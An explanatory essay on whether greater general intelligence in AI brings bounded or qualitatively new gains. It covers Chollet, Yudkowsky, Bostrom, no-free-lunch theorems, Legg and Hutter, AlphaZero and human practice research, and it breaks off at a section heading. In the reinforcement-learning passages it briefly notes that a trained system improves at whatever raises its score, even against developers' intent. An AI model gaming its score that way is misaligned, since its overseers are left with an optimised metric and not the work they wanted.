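# Whether general problem-solving ability brings qualitatively new capabilities or only bounded gains

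## The question and the terms it needs

General problem-solving ability is the capacity to do well on many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. AI systems have gained much of it in a few years, and researchers disagree about where the gains lead. François Chollet, the AI researcher who wrote the Keras programming library, thinks that intelligence has an optimum and that able people are already fairly close to it, so the remaining gains will be small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about self-improving AI since 1998, thinks that intelligence can go far beyond the human level and that a machine could surpass people much as people surpass chimpanzees.

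Chollet thinks better AI brings bounded gains, meaning improvements that shrink towards zero as performance nears a ceiling. A ceiling is the best performance that anyone or anything could achieve on a task. Yudkowsky thinks better AI could bring qualitatively new capabilities, meaning abilities to do things that were not practically possible before, rather than to do familiar things better or faster.

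The two men have not always argued about the same thing. Yudkowsky set out his case in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. He was answering an essay about the intelligence explosion, a process in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next come faster. Chollet's remarks about an optimum come from a series of posts in March 2026, which the economics writer Noah Smith reprints in his newsletter Noahpinion. Whether intelligence has an optimum and whether it speeds up its own improvement are separate questions, and a person can hold any combination of views on them.

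### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about very capable AI usually mix four questions.

1. Breadth: can one system learn every field?
2. Height: how far above the best human can a system go in a given field?
3. Reach: what does that ability achieve in the world?
4. Feedback: does the ability speed up further gains in ability?

AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, shows how much the answers on height and breadth can differ. It taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself, and within three days it had surpassed everything people had worked out about the game over centuries. The answer on height is therefore an emphatic yes, but the answer on breadth is no, because the trained program plays only Go. On feedback, Yudkowsky himself points out that Go ability rose sharply without any AI redesigning itself. He says he would now frame the general question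 as one of "capability gain", with self-improvement as only one possible cause.

Smith takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks people may already be near the theoretical maximum at some kinds of thinking, such as finding patterns in sparse data and forming judgements from them. He writes that AI will surpass the mathematician Terence Tao at mathematics but may never be much better than a thoughtful person at deciding where to have lunch. So he doubts that large parts of mental life have much height. He still expects great reach, because a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers allow, and because computers can store and search far more data than any person can.

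He describes the present as the reverse. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years, while employment and productivity statistics looked much as they had before. So far, that is height without much reach, but observations from a single point in time can't distinguish a small effect from a late one.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that intelligence is not a single number, that capabilities can hit plateaus, and that greater intelligence may not always turn into greater power. They make these concessions, which concern reach and partly height, in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But they claim that none of these limits has to fall near the human range.

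Someone can also accept feedback and reject height. Even if an AI system never became a better programmer than a competent engineer, ten thousand copies of it working through the night might still produce the next version sooner.

Height varies by field and depends on whether the best human may use tools. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith quotes, accept that AI has left people far behind in chess, but predict that it will not meaningfully beat trained forecasters at calling elections. Their reason is irreducible error, the error that remains even for an ideal predictor because the outcome is partly random or the needed data are missing. Tools matter because someone who multiplies ten-digit numbers badly unaided can do it perfectly with a pocket calculator. Chollet uses this point to argue against large claims for machines. He grants that they will have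 faster processing and unlimited memory, but says people can mostly get the same things from their tools.

### Skill and learning efficiency

Skill is how well a system performs one particular task, however it acquired the ability. Learning efficiency is how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge. In people the two are so closely linked that everyday speech hardly separates them. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who learned chess well could probably have learned other hard things.

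Chess engines show that a system can be very skilled at one task with almost no ability to learn others. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world's best player, by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves and scoring the resulting positions with rules its engineers had built in. It could learn almost nothing else, because it had no way to turn experience at a new activity into skill. Chollet (2019) observes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that neither the machine nor the know-how behind it carried over to anything except similar board games. Learning researchers would say there was no transfer, which is improvement on one task that comes from practice on a different one.

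Chollet turned this difference into a formal definition. His set-up has a learner, a task such as chess, and two phases. In the training phase, the learner writes a program that responds to situations in the task, such as board positions. The task returns a score and some feedback, which the learner uses to update itself and write a new program. This repeats until training stops. In the evaluation phase, the last program, now frozen, responds to new situations without the learner's help. Skill is the frozen program's average score over all the evaluations it could face. A task's "ceiling" here means the highest score that any program could achieve on it. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently the learner acquires skill across a range of tasks, after allowing for its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks depart from what it has seen.

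Three terms from AI practice map onto this scheme.

In training, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step so that the model's outputs score better on many examples or attempts. Developers then usually freeze the numbers before people use the model.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and making high-scoring ones more likely. It works best on checkable tasks, meaning those whose results can be scored quickly, reliably and with few resources, such as playing chess or writing a formal proof.

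A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, with known answers or a fixed scoring method, that lets researchers compare systems on equal terms. It measures skill at those problems. A high score is weak evidence of learning efficiency if the developers knew what kind of problem to expect.

The last point follows from Chollet's observation that developers can "buy" skill without any gain in learning efficiency, either by putting the knowledge in by hand, as IBM did, or by supplying endless data. He imagines a plain lookup table that stores a good move for every situation it has met and, in a new situation, picks the move stored for the most similar one. The table's inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that make a learner prefer some explanations of its data over others, is that similar situations call for the same move. With unlimited practice data it could master any video game, but however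 large it grew, it would still fail at anything unlike its stored cases.

A real system, OpenAI's Five, comes close to this. It was trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players in a cut-down version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, players below champion level found strategies within days that beat it reliably. Chollet concluded that the neural networks of 2019 resembled the lookup table, but he left open that later ones might generalise better.

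The difference between skill and learning efficiency matters in this dispute because a limit on one is not automatically a limit on the other. If two learners start with the same knowledge and reach the same chess rating, one after 200 games and the other after two million, they are equally skilled, but the first learned ten thousand times more efficiently. If no learner could reach that rating in fewer than 150 games, the faster learner has almost no efficiency left to gain, but its skill can keep rising as it plays more. Chollet's optimum concerns efficiency, and he calls intelligence a "conversion ratio". Yudkowsky writes about the power of a cognitive system and what it can get done, which is closer to an older definition that Chollet also cites, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Some of the disagreement is therefore about which quantity to call intelligence.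 Chollet himself says that his definition is one useful choice among several.

### Three ways to exceed a human mind

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for an intellect that far outperforms people in nearly every field of interest, so the term covers both the range and the level of ability. He distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and can be improved by adding minds or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people, in practice, cannot do at all, though it need not be faster or better than people at the tasks they can do. Bostrom illustrated this form with the gap between humans and other animals, and the gap between people who have a particular mental faculty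 and people who lack it.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, uses the analogy of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. Speed and numbers are not interchangeable. Someone who thinks ten times faster will find a fact on the internet about ten times sooner, while ten people who search side by side will find it only a little sooner than one. Yudkowsky gives the example of a chess game that Kasparov won against thousands of people, who chose their moves together in an online forum, led by four chess masters. This was a single game, and the result has less bearing on work that splits up well, such as cataloguing proteins, because a chess move is hard to divide into parts.

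"Qualitatively new" refers to the quality form. On one reading, though, nothing a computer does could be new in kind, because a patient person with a pencil and enough paper could follow any AI program's instructions by hand and so, in principle, produce whatever the program produces. The Foresight Institute's *intelligence and the chinese room* contains this argument and an estimate that working by hand would be about a quadrillion times slower. At that rate, one second of the computer's work would take the person some 32 million years. This is why the definition of a qualitatively new capability says "at any practical cost". The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* page guards against the same problem by requiring the system to be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

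If the test is whether a task is feasible in practice, the forms are harder to tell apart. A person cannot finish a calculation that would take a thousand years, but someone working a thousand times faster could finish it in one. Enough speed, or enough copies, can therefore yield some abilities that count as new. Only the quality form helps with tasks on which extra time and extra workers do not, such as an exam question that one candidate answers and another never would, however long the exam lasted.

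Bostrom also thought the forms would eventually converge, because a mind of any one kind could work on building the others. This assumes that the answer to the question about feedback is yes.

### Three shapes of return

The term "diminishing returns" comes up often in this debate and covers two quite different patterns. In the table, the input might be computing power, hours of practice or problem-solving ability itself. The output is whatever result one cares about, in arbitrary units, so only the pattern along each row is meaningful.

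| Input (x) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Logarithmic: log₁₀ x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Saturating: x/(1+x) | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

On the linear curve, ten times the input gives ten times the output. On the logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in input adds the same fixed amount, so equal gains require more and more input, but output has no ceiling. On the saturating curve, the ceiling is 1, and successive tenfold increases add about 0.41, then 0.08, then 0.009. Only this curve describes a bounded gain in the strict sense. Chollet compares it to a ball that engineers keep making rounder, though past a certain point it is already nearly a sphere. Evidence that further progress requires more and more input fits the logarithmic and saturating curves equally well, at least early on, so it does not show that a ceiling is near.

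Each link between computing power and results in the world has its own curve. More computing power may raise skill logarithmically, while skill may raise results along a saturating curve. The term "returns to intelligence" refers to the second link, which is how much more a system achieves in the world for each increase in its problem-solving ability. This curve is often flattened by a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process because added intelligence does not speed it up. For example, even the most brilliant drug developer has to wait years to learn a medicine's long-term effects on patients.

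The formula for the saturating curve also doesn't specify where humans sit on it. If the best people are at an input of 100, they already have 99 per cent of what is possible. If they are at 0.01, the ceiling is about a hundred times their present performance. Yudkowsky accepts that physical law sets limits, but objects to the inference that anything limited must be modest, remarking that a supernova is not infinitely hot either. He and Chollet could agree on the shape of the curve and still disagree about its implications, because they place people at different points on it. The human position may well differ between chess, drug design and election forecasting.

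## Whether one learner could master every field in principle

AlphaGo Zero mastered Go but could play no other game. People who doubt that a single system could do as well in every field often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result from the 1990s. The theorem is sound, but it rules out less than they think.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied search problems. Such a problem has a finite set of candidate solutions, each with a cost that the searcher discovers only by trying it. A search algorithm is a rule that picks the next candidate in light of the costs found so far. They proved that any two algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes this as:

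Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, B)

A and B are any two algorithms, f is a problem, meaning one way of assigning costs to the candidates, and m is the number of different candidates tried. Φ is a score for the results, such as the lowest cost found, and E is the expected score for that algorithm on that problem. Σ_f adds up the expected scores over every possible problem, counting each once, so the formula describes an average in which all problems are equally likely.

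The theorem holds for the same reason that no order of turning over the cards in a properly shuffled pack finds the ace of spades sooner on average than any other. When all assignments of costs are equally likely, the costs already seen carry no information about the rest. A searcher looking for the highest point of a landscape would then do as well by walking downhill as by walking uphill. This sounds absurd because people picture real landscapes, where high ground tends to lie next to high ground. In nearly all possible landscapes, height varies at random from one step to the next.

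In 1996 Wolpert published a companion result about learning from examples. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with a person who guesses each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Someone who always guesses "tasty" makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three and three mistakes in the last. There are 128 possible methods of guessing from the previous days, and all of them have this same record, though different methods do well in different histories. If the eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average.

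### A rule on thirty inputs

A larger example shows how much difference a little structure makes. Suppose a doctor wants to predict whether a drug will help a patient, using 30 yes/no facts about them. These can combine in 2³⁰ ways, just over a billion. A rule assigns a yes or no to each combination, so there are 2 to the power of 2³⁰ possible rules, a number with about 323 million digits.

If every rule is equally likely, the right answer for each combination is like a separate coin toss. Exactly half of the rules that fit all the patients seen so far predict that the drug will help the next new kind of patient, and the other half predict that it won't. The doctor's accuracy on unseen combinations is therefore 50 per cent, whether after ten patients or 500 million. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that treating all rules as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

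Now suppose that only three of the facts matter, though the doctor does not know which. There are 4,060 ways to choose three facts from 30. Three yes/no facts combine in eight ways, which allows 2⁸ = 256 rules for each choice, so there are 4,060 × 256 = 1,039,360 candidates. (This counts a few rules more than once, which does no harm here.) The doctor can strike out every candidate that gets a patient wrong and keep any one that survives. A standard result in learning theory gives the number of patients, n, that is enough:

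n = (1/ε)(ln H + ln 1/δ)

H is the number of candidate rules and ln is the natural logarithm. The doctor will accept an error rate of up to ε and a chance of up to δ that the chosen rule does worse than that. For 95 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, and the formula gives 20 × (13.85 + 3.00), or about 337 patients.

The formula works because a candidate that is wrong about more than 5 per cent of patients has less than a 0.95 chance of being right about one patient, and less than a 0.95ⁿ chance of being right about all n. Multiplying 0.95ⁿ by the number of candidates gives an upper limit on the chance that any such candidate is right about all n. After 337 patients, that limit is below 5 per cent.

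The same formula shows the price of assuming less.

| What the learner takes for granted | Number of candidate rules | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| One fact matters | 120 | 156 |
| Three facts matter | 1,039,360 | 337 |
| Ten facts matter | a number with 316 digits | about 14,600 |
| Nothing | a number with 323 million digits | about 14.9 billion |

The last entry exceeds the number of possible combinations, so the formula guarantees nothing there. The rows above it are more encouraging for building a general learner, because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 120 candidates to a million only about doubles the number of examples. A learner can therefore consider a great many candidates with modestly more examples, as long as it rules some out in advance.

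The guarantee fails if the true rule is not on the list. Suppose the drug helps exactly those patients for whom an even number of the 30 answers is yes. Every rule that uses only three facts is then right for exactly half of all combinations, and no amount of data will make the doctor's method work. The true rule is orderly and takes one sentence to state, and a learner that considered even-or-odd rules would find it quickly. Practice works where the world has structure that fits the learner's inductive bias.

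### How much structure real problems share

The obvious objection to the theorem is that real problems are not all equally likely. Wolpert agrees that they need not be, and says he uses the uniform average to compare algorithms, not to describe the world. But he thinks the objection proves little, because an uneven distribution of problems could favour a bad algorithm as easily as a good one. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems that actually come up.

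Wolpert's best example is cross-validation, the standard practice of hiding part of the data, testing several methods on that part and keeping the best one. He imagines one scientist who does this and another who keeps the worst method. Averaged over all possible worlds, the two do equally well. Anyone would prefer the first scientist, but Wolpert points out that nobody has written down the assumption about the world that justifies this preference.

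*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, shows that the theorem applies to a narrower set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the costs among the candidates of any problem in the set always produces another problem in the set. Sets of real problems rarely meet this condition. If similar candidates tend to have similar costs, for instance, a shuffle will usually destroy the pattern. Igel and Toussaint also show that if someone picks the likelihoods of the different problems at random, the chance of meeting the theorem's conditions is zero. Some algorithms therefore almost certainly beat others on average on real problems, though this does not show which ones.

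A general learner needs more than this, since the structure in biology might have nothing in common with the structure in airline timetables. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data from very different fields are alike in that short computer programs can reproduce them. The length of the shortest program that outputs some data is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. Random data almost never have a short program. The chance that a random string of bits has a program at least 100 bits shorter than the string is below one in 10²⁹.

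Researchers tested whether neural networks lean towards simple patterns whatever the subject. They took tables of data on matters such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged the numbers into grids like the dots of a picture, and used them to train networks designed to recognise images. The networks still learned to predict the answers, and the researchers could prove limits on their error rates for new cases. In another experiment, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 strongly preferred number sequences that simple formulas can generate, and larger versions preferred them more. Even untrained language models, whose internal numbers are random, had some of this preference.

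So a single learner with a mild taste for simplicity can do well in fields that have nothing obvious in common. Goldblum and colleagues also found that a program can choose between learning methods by cross-validation with little loss, which suggests that an expert need not pick the right specialist for each subject. But people collect and publish data sets on subjects where they already expect to find a pattern, and a general learner may do worse on problems that nobody has managed to turn into a data set. The experiments also don't show that a general learner would match a specialist in every field, only that it would do much better than chance.

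### A score over all possible worlds

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to measure generality directly. The older definition that Chollet cites, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, is theirs, and they turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is a complete rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything a computer program could simulate that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. It could be a game of noughts and crosses or a stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, which gives the environment a weight of 2^(−K(μ)). Σ_μ adds up the weighted rewards over all such environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the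 resulting score.

Unlike the no-free-lunch average, this score gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit program counts for about a millionth. With these weights, some agents score higher than others, and there is a best possible agent, which Hutter had already described under the name AIXI. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

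The weights depend on program length, which depends on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the ranking of agents therefore depends on the language too. AIXI scores close to the minimum under some languages, and for any agent that a computer could run, there is a language under which it scores close to the maximum. In one construction, AIXI starts with a strong belief that any departure from some arbitrary routine will bring zero reward for ever, so it sticks to the routine and never finds out that the belief is false. A learner that predicts but does not act avoids this problem, because it receives the evidence whatever it believes, and changing the language adds only a limited number of mistakes.

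Natural choices of language may behave better. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a practical test that uses random programs in one simple language as environments for agents. Agents that the researchers expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the language had little effect on the results. But ranking a few simple agents sensibly is a weak test. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), the measure is also biased toward simple environments, because performance in environments of at most 100 bits almost completely determines the score, although nearly all environments are more complex. An agent could therefore fail at everything people find difficult with very little effect on its score.

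Legg and Hutter's formula therefore gives a precise meaning to "good at everything", but only relative to a choice about which worlds matter most. The no-free-lunch theorem leads to the same conclusion, since a general learner needs an inductive bias, and whether it counts as general depends on which problems one wants it to solve.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

In December 2025 two well-known AI researchers argued in public about whether even people pass the test. Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's article *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks people are highly specialised and only seem general. He said that people play chess badly compared with machines because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of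 possible moves, while robots still cannot do what any cat can.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the practical side of the no-free-lunch theorem, and agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he said that human brains and foundation models, which are large AI models trained on very broad data, are approximate Turing machines, so their design allows them to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step calculation, given enough time and memory. He answered the chess example by saying it was remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

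LeCun set out his side at greater length in February 2026 in a position paper with three other researchers, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The four say they were not confusing the two ideas, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they say, a person with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. On their account, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human chess player, is good at chess for a human but not objectively good at it.

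LeCun and his colleagues are right that people can learn to solve only a sliver of all possible problems. But almost all the others are like the doctor's coin-toss rules, which have no pattern to learn. No possible learner could solve them, so failing at them is a poor reason to call people specialised. Chess is a better example, because it has plenty of structure that people can't fully exploit. It shows that human ability is uneven even on problems well worth solving.

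Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that AI developers should stop aiming at generality. They reason that if a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over ever more tasks, the share for each approaches zero, and a specialist will win. This assumes that each task needs its own share. When tasks have structure in common, learning one reduces the work of learning the next, and experiments by Goldblum and colleagues suggest that such common structure is widespread. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that training on several related tasks can help, but they also cite negative transfer, in which unrelated tasks compete for a model's capacity and make it worse at each. Their main practical example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made dramatic gains by concentrating on that one problem. AlphaFold is good evidence that a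 specialist can solve a problem first, but weaker evidence that a general system with the same resources, and with AlphaFold's training data among its own, would do worse.

Their proposed goal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do and to perform useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's learning efficiency, but they reject his use of people as the standard. They don't define "useful", so nobody could yet check whether a system meets the definition.

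The two camps disagree less about breadth than their language suggests. Most people who talk about artificial general intelligence would be satisfied with a system that could learn to beat people at every human task. LeCun and his colleagues expect such a system to consist of many specialised parts, and they count a model that sends different questions to different parts of itself as specialised. By that standard, a single machine that predicted protein structures with one module and folded laundry with another would be specialised, even though it could do both. The remaining dispute is partly about how much the parts can share before they interfere with each other, which is an engineering question.

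### Deutsch's universal explainers

Hassabis's argument applies to people as well as to AI models, and the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, has drawn a stronger conclusion from similar premises. He holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. If so, an AI could think faster and remember more than a person, but it could not understand anything that people could never understand.

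Deutsch gives the argument in two steps in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*. First, he says the brain is a computer that can run any program, limited only by speed and memory, and people can raise both limits with the same technology that would make an AI faster. Second, he responds to the astronomer Martin Rees, who has suggested that some concepts may be as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, and that extra memory would not help because the brain lacks the right specialised parts. Deutsch replies that any such part could only be another computer that exchanges signals with the rest of the brain. Engineers could in principle build a device that sends the same signals, and a person who had it could then understand the concept.

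Real brains are finite, whereas a true Turing machine has unlimited memory, so nobody is universal in the strict sense. Storing an arbitrary yes/no rule on 100 binary inputs, for example, takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits, far more than all the computers on Earth can hold. Deutsch can accept this objection without much damage to his argument, because the same limit applies to machines, and a rule that takes so much space to write down has no explanation for a learner to miss.

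Problems that do have structure, but need more memory or time than a person has, are a harder case for his argument. He concedes that some travelling salesman problems, which ask for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. For 30 cities there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible routes, and a computer that checked a trillion of them every second would need about 140 billion years. A method known since the 1960s finds the best route in under a trillion steps, but it builds up billions of partial results. Someone writing down one of these every second would need more than two centuries. A computer with enough memory can finish the job in about a second, so in practice its greater speed and memory give it a different kind of ability.

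Deutsch answers that the person should use the computer. That is a complete answer for a list of cities, where the person only wants the route, but it is less convincing for explanations. Suppose the shortest explanation of some disease involves thousands of interacting causes, none of which makes sense without the others. A person could check each step with a computer's help and confirm that a treatment works, and still not understand the disease the way people understand why a bridge stands up. Deutsch would say that such a person needs a larger working memory, connected to the brain as closely as the brain's own parts are to each other. Nothing known forbids that, but Patel doubts that anyone could expand the brain's speed and memory as easily as the argument requires. Until someone does, an AI could have explanations that no living person could understand. It is an open question whether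 important explanations of that size exist. The success of short theories in physics suggests that many important explanations are much smaller, but biology gives less reason to expect this.

A universal computer can run any program it is given, but it may not be able to write that program. A school calculator with enough added memory could in principle run AlphaGo Zero, but it would never have invented it. A universal explainer must be able to create new explanations, and the theory of computation does not guarantee that people can do this. Deutsch's case therefore rests on a further conjecture, that there is only one kind of ability to create explanations and that people have it in full.

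Patel challenges this by pointing to differences between people. He says that 21 to 24 per cent of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle with tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asks whether they could all create a theory of quantum computing. Deutsch says that, barring brain damage, they could learn to, but they lack ideas and interests that they never got from their surroundings. He compares them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel then cites studies of identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggests that some unidentified trait shared by the twins might lead both sets of parents to treat them alike. That is possible, but Patel's explanation, that genes affect how well a brain learns,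 is simpler and does not require a trait nobody has found.

Deutsch's principle could hold even if he is wrong in this exchange, because a slower learner with unlimited time might eventually master the same material. But if two people with the same range in principle can differ so much in what they learn in a lifetime, we can infer little from equal range about how a person and an AI would compare over any period that matters.

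## What unlimited practice produces in a trained system

How much a learner achieves in a given period depends partly on how much it practices, and AI systems can practice far more than people. A program can play tens of millions of games of chess in a working day, more than a person could play in a lifetime. Practice on that scale has produced superhuman skill in board games, but it has helped much less with work whose quality nobody can measure quickly.

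### The practice loop

In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, such as a game of chess, and a person or a program scores it. The training software then adjusts the system, and the system tries again.

Each adjustment is small, so training needs a fast supply of attempts. It also needs a reliable score, because the system will get better at whatever raises the score, even if its developers wanted something else. And the task has to stay the same during training, or the early lessons will no longer apply. Board games meet all three conditions because a computer can play against itself at any hour, and the rules determine who won and don't change.

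DeepMind's AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, is the clearest example. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, without any human games. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a forecast of the result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's internal numbers are random at the start, so both outputs are useless at first.

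Before each move, AlphaZero explores 800 imaginary lines of play. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to promising positions and moves it has seldom tried. If 600 of the 800 lines begin with the same move, that move gets a probability of 0.75 in a second set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p, because they come from looking ahead. AlphaZero plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network to make the following quantity smaller:

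l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part shrinks as the forecast gets closer to the real result. If the network forecast 0.2 and the player won, this part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, while a forecast of 0.5 would have reduced it to 0.25. The second part, a sum over all possible moves, shrinks as the network's initial estimate p gets closer to π. (The full formula also has a small penalty on extreme internal numbers.) So the network learns to find immediately what previously took 800 lines of play to find. The next search starts from that better estimate and finds even better moves.

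Playing against itself also gives AlphaZero an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game and learn almost nothing from the results about which moves were better.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games against itself | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Strong program it overtook | Stockfish, after 4 hours | Elmo, in under 2 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours |
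| Opponent in a final match of 100 games | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training |
| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

The training times alone are misleading, because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. Someone who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. In Chollet's terms, AlphaZero reached a very high level of skill with poor learning efficiency. This was feasible because each game took less than four seconds of one chip's time.

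*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, treats AlphaZero as the first proof that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the method, since Silver and colleagues used the same network design for chess, shogi and Go and changed only one setting, the amount of randomness in exploration. But they trained a separate network for each game, starting from random numbers. The chess network had no training in shogi, even though the two games are closely related.

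### What practice does for people

In 1993 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues argued that differences in deliberate practice largely account for differences in human performance. Deliberate practice is structured activity designed to improve performance, as opposed to playing for pleasure or money. The best violinists in their study estimated they had practised more than 10,000 hours by age 20, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600.

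Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested the claim by pooling 88 studies with 11,135 participants. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives their corrected figures. Differences in deliberate practice explain 24 per cent of the variance in performance in games, 23 per cent in music, 20 per cent in sports, 5 per cent in education and 1 per cent in the professions. Variance measures how widely people's results are spread. The 24 per cent for games corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49, which is strong by the standards of psychology, but most of the differences between people still come from other causes. The figure for the professions comes from only 321 people, so it is much less certain than the others.

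These percentages measure how much of the difference between people practice explains, not how much it improves each person. If everyone practised for the same number of hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, however much it had helped each one. Hambrick and colleagues accept that the gains can be massive. They cite a college student who went from remembering about 7 random digits in a row to remembering 79 after more than 200 hours of training.

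In a study of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club, the players who had become masters estimated that it had taken them between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice. Memory errors probably account for some of this nearly eightfold difference but are unlikely to explain all of it. This suggests that learning efficiency varies a lot, even among people who become very good.

Ericsson's side disputes the low percentages. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* objects that the 2014 analysis used a looser definition of deliberate practice than the original. According to *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, Ericsson and a colleague reanalysed the studies that met stricter criteria and found that practice accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance, after a correction for unreliable measurement. Hambrick and colleagues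 reply that Ericsson has shifted his criteria over the years. In one commentary he rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own that he had earlier cited as support. The true share probably depends on which activities count as practice, which remains unsettled.

The comparison between fields is more relevant here, because it shows where practice makes the most difference. Macnamara and colleagues sorted activities by how predictable their circumstances are. In their original, uncorrected figures, practice explained 24 per cent of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 per cent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 per cent in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft.

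Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied the successes of firefighters and nurses. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they mostly agreed. They concluded that experience produces real skill if the situation offers reliable clues and the person has enough opportunity to learn them. For example, intensive care nurses can spot infections in newborn babies before blood tests do, because the early signs exist and the nurses see many sick babies. The paper cites a review that found real expertise in chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges, but poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges.

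Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he never washed his hands between patients, he infected them. He had plenty of practice, and the results always confirmed his hunches, so he became more confident without becoming more skilled. An AI system trained on a faulty score would go wrong in the same way much faster.

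### Checkable tasks and language models

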